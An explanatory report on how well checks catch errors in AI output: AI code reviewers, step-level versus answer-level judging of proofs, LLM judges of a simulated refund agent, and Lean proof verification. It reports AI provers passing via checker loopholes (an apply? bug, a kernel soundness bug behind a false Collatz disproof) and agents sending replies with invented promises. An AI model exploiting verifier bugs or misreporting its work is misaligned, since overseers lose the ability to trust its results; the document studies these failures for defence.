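| Haiku | 78%, 64%, 51% | 74%, 52%, 48% |

More effort still goes with fewer wrong acceptances, but with 23 patches the difference between low and high effort is no longer statistically clear for any model. The data also no longer show that Opus does about as well at medium effort as at high. This is partly because the sample is smaller. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the six patches that clearly break a requirement, but six is too few to give a reliable rate.

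Opus 5.5 sorted the patches and was also one of the reviewers. If it takes a lenient view of what an issue requires, it would do so in both roles, so people need to repeat the sorting before anyone relies on it. The decision can be difficult. In the password example, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, the issue is a request for a particular way of passing the password, with no mention of passwords that are not text. A reader who judges the 25 patches only against the issue might not call them wrong, though a stricter reader would.

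An over-strict test can label a correct patch as wrong, so a reviewer that correctly accepts the patch is scored as having missed an error. If one in five of the patches labelled wrong were actually correct, Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort would be 33% instead of 45%.

Yu and colleagues looked for such tests by hand, found them in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out those 53 tasks would reduce the count to 1,683. Yu and colleagues call 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the latter.

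People cannot always tell whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an audit that ran agents' patches and the official fixes on the same inputs to find differences in behaviour. People then inspected 77 suspicious patches and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were correct, but 51 remained uncertain. In an older study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

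OpenAI has found the same fault in the original benchmark tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That rate can't be applied to the other tasks, because faulty tests are one reason models fail. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

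### Finding a bug without a description of the problem

In the effort experiment, the reviewer could compare each patch with an issue. In daily use, it more often receives a pull request, a proposed change with a title and a short description but no hint of what might be wrong with it.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task by tracing known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. On 174 such requests, the best systems were GPT-5-mini, which found 33.7% of the known bugs, and GPT-5.2, which found 33.0%. Each criticised and revised its own first review. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though LLM judges rated 78% of its comments useful.

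Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) concluded from the first version of the *CR-Bench* benchmark, published in March, that pressing a reviewer to find more bugs adds noise. Results from the second version do not support this. Self-criticism raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models tested, although the gain in detection for GPT-5.2 was only three to six percentage points and not statistically clear.

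*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) gives much higher figures, from a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change went in. In the other half, the bug had escaped review and was reported and fixed later. Within its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped review, at an average cost of $2.97 per review.

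Better models probably explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the October benchmark, almost the same as its 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2, although the set-ups differ. But the October benchmark measures only recall. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and nobody counted how many were wrong.

Looking harder helped here too, but some methods were much cheaper than others. Raising the effort of a small model, GPT-5.6-luna, from low to maximum increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking for a comprehensive list of findings, instead of only the important ones, added about five percentage points for three of the four models at roughly the same cost, but did little for Opus 5, which already wrote the longest lists. Using several agents on each review added less than three points on average and cost almost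 four times as much.

### Bugs that the changed lines do not show

A pull request shows the reviewer a diff, the list of lines that the change adds or removes. Some bugs are visible in the diff, such as an inverted condition. To find others, the reviewer must check how the rest of the project uses the changed code, know how an outside library behaves, or run the program. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for other bugs, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change.

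One pull request to GitExtensions, a program for managing code, had a bug that left a library file out of the version sent to users. Opus 5 proved this by installing the development tools and writing a small program to inspect the output. Such investigations were rare. Across ten models, running code made up about 8% of the steps, while reading and searching made up 75%.

The difference matters most in private code. Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two large company repositories, where the detection rate was up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. That gap accounts for about a fifth of the drop. For CR-Bench-v2, a language model removed defects that it judged undetectable from the code change, so the set should have been easier than everyday work. The best systems tested on it still missed two thirds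 of the defects.

A reviewer with a wider view can still miss the bug. In the October benchmark, the six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. The code's author had explained the condition's purpose in a comment and in the pull request description, and the models treated this explanation as evidence that the code worked.

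AI reviewers do far worse on files that no test can check. Many projects now include files that tell AI agents, in ordinary language, how to work on the code. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gathered 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files. Three AI reviewers with access to the full repository raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of these concerns. The human reviewers often objected that an instruction was unnecessary, out of date or factually wrong. One file told agents to use a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist, a mistake that the repository itself may not reveal.

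### What laboratories report about their own reviewers

OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every pull request inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, the share of comments that are right, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to post the findings that maximise this quantity:

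P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

By this rule, a comment can be correct and still not worth posting, such as one about a typo in somebody's private research notes. A model that had the whole repository and could run code found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

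In OpenAI's tests, a small review budget was enough to find a large share of the known serious bugs, and a larger one mostly reduced false alarms. In the Django experiment, more effort mostly reduced false acceptances. OpenAI's test set may explain the difference. It consisted of problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out bugs that only a deeper review would reveal. OpenAI also found that detection fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank.

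Anthropic's reviewer runs several agents in parallel, using more for larger changes, and tries to verify each finding before posting it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 (InfoQ, 2026), compared with 12 cents for Opus at high effort on the Django patches. None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

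Precision looks much worse in a public comparison. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing reviewer, tested 12 configurations on a shared benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 23% to 29% of the known problems with two of the models it ran on, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched a known problem. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the known problems, and 28% of its comments matched one. The OpenCodeReview tool found 12% to 20% of the problems, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one.

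These results do not directly contradict Anthropic's 1%. The benchmark tested a different tool, and it understates precision because it counts a comment as wrong if it matches nothing on a fixed list, even if the comment describes a real bug. Anthropic counts a comment as wrong only if an engineer marks it wrong, which probably overstates precision.

Both laboratories present their reviewers as an aid to people. Anthropic's does not approve pull requests, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Favoring precision suits that use because a person may still catch what the reviewer leaves out. If nobody reads the change afterwards, any suspected error that the reviewer leaves out is accepted with it. OpenAI instead accepts more false alarms in the automated checks it uses in training its models, to catch as many mistakes as possible.

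## Does judging each step catch errors that judging the whole answer misses?

Many outputs come with a record of how they were produced, such as the lines of a proof or the list of tools an AI agent used before replying to a customer. An *outcome check* judges only the final answer. A *process check* judges each step in the record, so it can reject a right answer that came from wrong reasoning.

Moving from an outcome check to a process check changes two parts of check depth. The checker judges each step instead of the whole answer, and it has to see the steps to do so. If the process check catches more errors, either change could be the reason. Proofs help separate the two changes because the steps are the answer, so every judge sees them. With agent runs, an experimenter can show the steps to the judge or hide them.

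### Right answers from wrong steps

The distinction between judging steps and judging answers comes from research on how to train models to solve problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used grade-school word problems with whole-number answers to train one model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers at almost the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%.

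Human annotators then read solutions that ended in the right answer and looked for mistakes in the steps. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions from the model trained on answers, and in 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see the mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough. The flawed solutions are near misses that a checker would accept if it compared only final answers.

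Uesato and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a checker trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with people's verdicts on the steps than with those labels. They warned that this might be specific to their dataset. In 2023, a larger study on competition problems found that feedback on steps trained models significantly better than feedback on answers. The study's 800,000 human labels on single steps are public.

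### Newer proofs hide their errors better

ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, measures how well a checker finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The checker must name that step or state that there is none. If r is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and p is the share of correct solutions that it passes, then

score = 2rp / (r + p)

This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, multiplied by 100 in the published tables. It is low whenever either rate is low, so a checker can't score well by passing everything.

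Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in a newer benchmark, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *Hard2Verify* uses 80 problems from mathematics competitions held since 2024. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and marked 780 steps as wrong.

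The errors are harder to find partly because 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. When a problem has a short answer, a checker that knows it or can work it out can treat a different answer as a sign of a mistake, but it can't do this with a proof. The models that wrote the solutions are also stronger, and stronger models make less obvious mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as checkers, and all three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the models that wrote them.

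The annotators also required each step to be properly justified as well as true. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Both errors are omissions, so nothing on the page looks wrong. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps.

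This standard makes the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 harder to interpret. More lenient marking would count some of the unjustified steps as correct, and Pandit and colleagues did not measure how much of the fall comes from the strict marking and how much from subtler mistakes.

Weak checkers failed by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where its published results imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones. GPT-5, the best checker tested, was better at detecting that a solution contained an error than at locating it. It scored 69.7 at naming the first wrong step, and 89.5 when it labelled every step but was graded only on whether the solution contained an error.

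ProcessBench has since become much easier. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker with only 4 billion parameters that scores 77.7, almost the same as the 72-billion-parameter model. It was trained on 3,200 solutions labeled only by final outcome, which supports the surprising result from 2022. On harder material, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes finding the earliest wrong step as difficult, even for strong checkers.

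### Asking for a verdict on every step

Pandit and colleagues also tested the effect of the unit of judgment by itself. They gave 23 models the same solutions, with the same information visible, and changed only the request. One request was to name the first wrong step. The other was to label every step as right or wrong, and a program then picked out the first step labelled wrong.

Asking for a label on every step helped mainly the models that were already good at the task. It raised scores for eight of the ten best models but only four of the other 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model can judge a step correctly.

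More reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. More reasoning in a single run helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B too, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick runs of that model made almost no difference.

### How small and large models judge proofs

Most users of a proof checker want one verdict on the whole proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compares two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models. Language models wrote the proofs in answer to olympiad problems, and human experts graded them.

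Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did at an average rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models. The two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models also changed their verdict more often when asked about the same proof three times.

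The judge commonly failed in two ways. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof. Other times it detected a missing argument, supplied it, and then passed the proof as if the writer had included it.

Under one of the three standard prompts, the judge must check the proof strictly, step by step. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. Balanced accuracy fell for every model, by as much as 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Naik and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a judge working this way overlooks the proof's overall structure, which can explain a step that looks wrong in isolation.

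Looking for different kinds of fault worked better than being strict in general. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent write prompts aimed at particular weaknesses. One has the judge try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs any repair, which uses the judge's tendency to fill gaps to find them. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the known error in all but a few of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. A language model had identified the known errors, and people checked only 15 of them.

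Used one at a time, these prompts raised too many false alarms, at rates of up to 37.3%. The final version therefore makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, and some of them matched the frontier models. All 12 calls cover the whole proof, so the gain came from more checking and more specific instructions, not from checking smaller parts of it.

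### Rewriting a proof into self-contained pieces

A step in an ordinary proof often depends on a definition or result from several pages earlier, so a checker can't judge the step in isolation. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, deal with this by rewriting the proof before checking it.

A language model divides the proof into modules, each of which states its assumptions, conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary mathematical language. The model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results the module relies on are true. Another call, the calibrator, reads all the error reports together with the original proof and decides which reported errors matter.

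One olympiad solution shows why judging each step can help. An early result is that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The rewritten proof lists the early result among the later lemma's assumptions, so the checker sees the two statements side by side and catches the difference.

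Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a plain judge that used the same model, on three sets of proofs:

- On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.
- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the new method found more of the errors and raised fewer other objections. Even so, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.
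- On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, expert referees had found 24 errors. The new method found 66% of them in one run and the plain judge found 54%, with almost equal precision.

The gain on the research problems is about three errors, so it is weak evidence by itself. The results on research papers are also uncertain, because some of the other objections may be real errors that the authors never reported.

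Barkallah and colleagues tested a version of their method without the rewriting, checking each original step of the Hard2Verify solutions in its own call with the whole solution in view. This took about as many calls as checking the modules, since the solutions had 9.3 steps on average and the rewritten proofs had 9.9 modules. Checking the original steps produced fewer false alarms than checking modules but missed more errors. Six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, found only as many errors as the plain judge found in one call. Hiding the rest of the solution made the results even worse.

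A single call that read the whole rewritten proof did better than the plain judge, so stating the assumptions explicitly helps even when the checker doesn't check each module separately. A person or model still has to review the separate verdicts in light of the whole proof, because accepting every objection to a module without the calibrator's review did worse than the plain judge.

### Correct steps that answer the wrong question

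A checker can examine every step of a proof and find no errors, even though the proof doesn't answer the question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened often when Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia includes a verifier, a language model that checks its solutions in ordinary language, and human mathematicians graded the solutions the verifier accepted.

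| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open in December 2025 | 700 |
| Answers that passed the model verifier | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers to the question that Erdős intended | 13 |

Of the 200 graded answers, all of which had passed the check, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The share counted as wrong rises to 93.5% if an answer must also address the intended question. These figures don't give the verifier's recall, because the mathematicians did not grade the answers it held back. The verifier was still useful because it narrowed 700 problems to few enough for a small team to read.

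The other 50 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not mean, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. The database website explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. In some cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. For problem 75, the website had copied the question accurately from one of his papers, but the paper's wording was flawed.

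Checking smaller units would not catch these errors, because each step follows from the question as Aletheia understood it. The checker also needs to consider the definitions and the purpose of the question. A formally checked proof has the same weakness if its formal statement repeats the misreading. For their research problems, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the theorem in the proof matches the problem as set. That would catch a proof of a different theorem, but not faulty wording in the problem itself.

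People also disagreed about what counts as a correct step. Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 justified an important deduction by citing "standard comparison theorems". Of the five mathematicians who graded the answer, four accepted this justification and one rejected it as too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the published paper uses a solution from another run.

Of the agent's 13 successes, nine had solutions in existing publications and only four seem to be new, so the total doesn't measure how many open problems the agent can solve. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the ratio of 13 to 700 mixes new solutions with literature searches, and that the 700 problems were "open" only according to the database's labels.

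### Four hundred runs at a simulated support desk

An AI agent that handles refunds can do something wrong and still send the customer the right message. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to measure how well LLM judges detect such faults. The agent has seven tools, for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and must follow a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and send a reply that states only what the records support.

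A fixed script carried out this procedure correctly 100 times. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying it. The correct run is the faulty run's *clean parent*. The payment tool does not check eligibility, so an agent can skip that check and still issue the right refund.

Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The step judge also received every thought, tool call and result, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

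As with the errors planted in citations, a judge can flag a faulty run for reasons unrelated to the fault, so recall alone is a poor way to compare the two. Mohammadi therefore also measured *paired discrimination*:

paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty runs − flag rate on their clean parents

A value of 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and none of the parents. A value of 0 means it flagged both equally often, so its verdicts give no sign that it detected the fault.

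| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply judge: recall | Reply judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
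| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step judge flagged none.

### Recall on faults that the judge could not see

For the first four types of fault, the reply judge received the same text as it did for the clean parent, so it could not have detected these faults. Its recall on them was still between 34% and 76% because it was flagging replies for other reasons, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

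The judge's recall differed across the four fault types because it flagged some kinds of reply more often than others. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds reduced by a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases in which the order had already been refunded, and none of the other 50. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund too much, only in a run that includes a refund. The judge tended to flag the replies in those runs anyway, so its recall on these two faults was about 75%. The two faulty lookups can happen in any run, so recall on them was close to 33%, the share of all clean runs that the judge flagged.

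Mohammadi repeated the test in October 2026 with the same prompts but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was zero both times.

Even when faults are sorted by seriousness, the reply judge's raw flag rates overstate how well it detects them, because it also flags many clean runs. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or an unresolved case and 45% of those that did not. Subtracting the flag rates on the clean parent runs leaves 39 and 5 percentage points. An even smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

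### Promises that the step judge let through

The step judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appears in the record. The judge checked all six steps, marked the procedure as followed, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

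The judge could see both the reply and the records, and its instructions included the rule that a reply may assert only what the records support. A keyword count suggests that the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 written verdicts, and that in 11 it mentioned the invented statement and accepted it. The judge seems to have checked that the agent sent a reply at the right point, without comparing each sentence of the reply with the records.

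Even the nine catches do not show that the judge can catch invented sentences in general. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher in all eight runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. Taking a majority vote over three runs tripled the cost and did not help, because in most of the missed cases none of the three runs had flagged the invented sentence. The experiment did not test the obvious remedy of checking each claim in the reply separately.

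### View and instruction tested separately

The two judges differed in what they saw and in what they had to do. In October, after publishing predictions, Mohammadi tested all four combinations. All four used the same model and output format, and each judge gave one verdict per run, with the number of the first wrong step if it found one. This time, the test also included the error-free version from which each faulty one was made.

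| What the judge saw | What it had to do | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination: reply unchanged | Paired discrimination: stops early | Paired discrimination: invented promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

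When the judge could not see the steps, telling it to check them did not help it catch faults that left the reply unchanged. Once it could see the steps, it caught most of these faults even when asked only to judge the reply. Seeing the steps therefore accounts for 0.69 of the improvement, and the instruction to check each step accounts for the remaining 0.31.

The instruction made a difference only for the two kinds of faulty lookup. When told to judge the reply, the judge that saw all the steps still caught all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check. But it caught only 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. It probably missed some of these because it was following its instructions, which were to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Asking for a check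 of every step might therefore add little for an operator who cares only about wrong payments, but it would help a lot if the procedure must be followed exactly.

Neither change clearly helped with invented promises. The differences between the four values in the last column are small enough to be chance.

### Planted faults and an agent's own mistakes

The zero for the reply judge would hold for any model that reads only the request and the reply. The other figures are less general because they come from one scripted support desk and two small models of an older generation. A stronger judge might well check the promises. With only 100 clean runs, the step judge's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of incoming runs were faulty, up to 45% of its flags could be false alarms.

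The experiment also used equal numbers of each fault, and two thirds of the faulty runs were designed to leave the reply unchanged. A real agent makes a different mix of mistakes. Mohammadi let the same 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself for 60 cases. Fixed rules identified 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. These rules cannot detect unnecessary lookups or invented promises, so the agent may have made those mistakes as well.

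On these runs, the reply judge had higher recall, flagging 11 of the 13 faulty runs compared with 6 for the step judge. But it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, while the step judge flagged 4. In the seven faulty runs that the step judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the case were resolved, a pattern that none of the planted faults had shown.

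## What does a proof assistant leave unchecked?

A proof assistant checks each step with fixed logical rules, so its verdict, unlike an LLM judge's, doesn't depend on how well a model reads the step. But somebody has to write both the statement and the proof in a formal language.

AI systems now do much of this writing in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. The timeline on the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, includes a 1.2-million-line proof from July 2026 that an AI system wrote with human guidance, and Anthropic's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hardly anyone will read such proofs line by line, so it matters which errors can get past Lean.

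### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a formal statement and a proof. Here is a very small one:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := ⟨hq, hp⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement. For any propositions p and q, it takes a proof of p called `hp` and a proof of q called `hq`, and concludes "q and p". The part after `:=` is the proof term, an expression (here a pair) that builds a proof of the conclusion from the proofs already available.

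Lean's kernel checks that each part of the term proves what the statement requires. The conclusion requires a proof of q followed by a proof of p, and the pair supplies them in that order. If the writer had put `⟨hp, hq⟩`, the first part would prove p instead of q, and the kernel would reject the theorem. The term for a research result is much longer, but the kernel checks all of it in the same way.

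People rarely write these terms by hand. They write tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and Lean runs them to build the term. A tactic may contain bugs, and a language model may have chosen it badly, but neither should matter, because the kernel checks the finished term.

A proof assistant's kernel checks every inference in a proof against formal rules. Running it again gives the same verdict, so repeating the check adds nothing. Errors can still come from faults in the kernel or the software around it, or from statements that don't mean what their readers think they mean.

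### From ticks in the editor to a sandboxed judge

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the last. How far a user should go depends on whether the proof might be malicious or is honest, meaning that it may contain mistakes but no attempt to deceive. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
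|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement | That the theorems and axioms it relies on are sound |
| Listing the axioms | Nothing the proof relies on is unfinished or rests on an unusual assumption | That the authors of imported libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel when it checks them again | That nobody has corrupted the stored files or the computer |
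| comparator | The theorem matches a trusted statement, and the proof passes outside the reach of the submitted code | The sandbox, comparator itself, at least one of the kernels, Lean's logic and the trusted statement |

A proof can easily pass the first check and fail the second. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. Suppose the proof of theorem A uses lemma B, and the proof of B is only `sorry`. Theorem A still gets its blue ticks, because A does follow from B. Listing the axioms behind A reveals the missing proof, because Lean treats it as an assumption and includes it in the list. The list for a finished proof should contain at most three standard axioms.

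The list also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well. Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check such a proof.

lean4checker reads the proofs that Lean saved to disk and puts them through the kernel again. This catches a tactic that slipped a theorem into the records without sending it to the kernel. However, Lean code can run arbitrary commands while Lean builds it, so a hostile library could take over the computer before lean4checker starts.

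Lean can report success when no theorem has gone through the ordinary kernel check. Before version 4.20.0, this could happen with the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found this fault in at least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any such loophole, because the training rewards whatever the checker accepts.

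comparator guards against deliberate cheating. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the result in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements together with every definition they use, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and sends the proof to the kernel. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, adds that the user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because hostile code could have altered the challenge file.

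Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. Their claim is doubtful if comparator works as documented, because a theorem that never reached the kernel should either be missing from the export or fail when the kernel checks it.

The manual's advice on this last check has changed. In an older edition of *Validating a Lean Proof*, comparator used only Lean's official kernel, so it would have missed a bug in that kernel. The December 2026 edition tells users who suspect malice to add the option `--paranoid`, which runs several kernels. It also lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for comparator, where the older edition listed only proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

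### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

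Kumar had produced the proof with help from AI. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Anyone who can prove False can prove every other statement, so a kernel with such a bug can't guarantee that a proof is valid if the prover exploits the bug. The Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour. These details come from de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes.

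The kernel had skipped one check on a rare kind of type definition. In normal use, another part of Lean catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel, so an honest user was unlikely to encounter the bug. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's underlying theory. According to the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a prover could exploit the bug even when the user ran comparator, the strictest check then available.

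nanoda should have been the safeguard. Chris Bailey wrote it independently of the official kernel, in a different programming language, and it did perform the check that Lean's kernel had skipped. But the version that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug of its own. The proof was built so that the part Lean's kernel never inspected was something the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so a user with the latest version would have been safe.

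Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

Readers did better than the kernels in this case. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof found the cheat, and so did Anthropic's model Claude. The post describes the stunt as part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival verifier that he co-wrote. The post's author is betting that within a year, some false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers. Reviewers would scrutinize a dull lemma in the middle of a long proof much less than a proof of a famous conjecture.

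### More bugs, and more kernels

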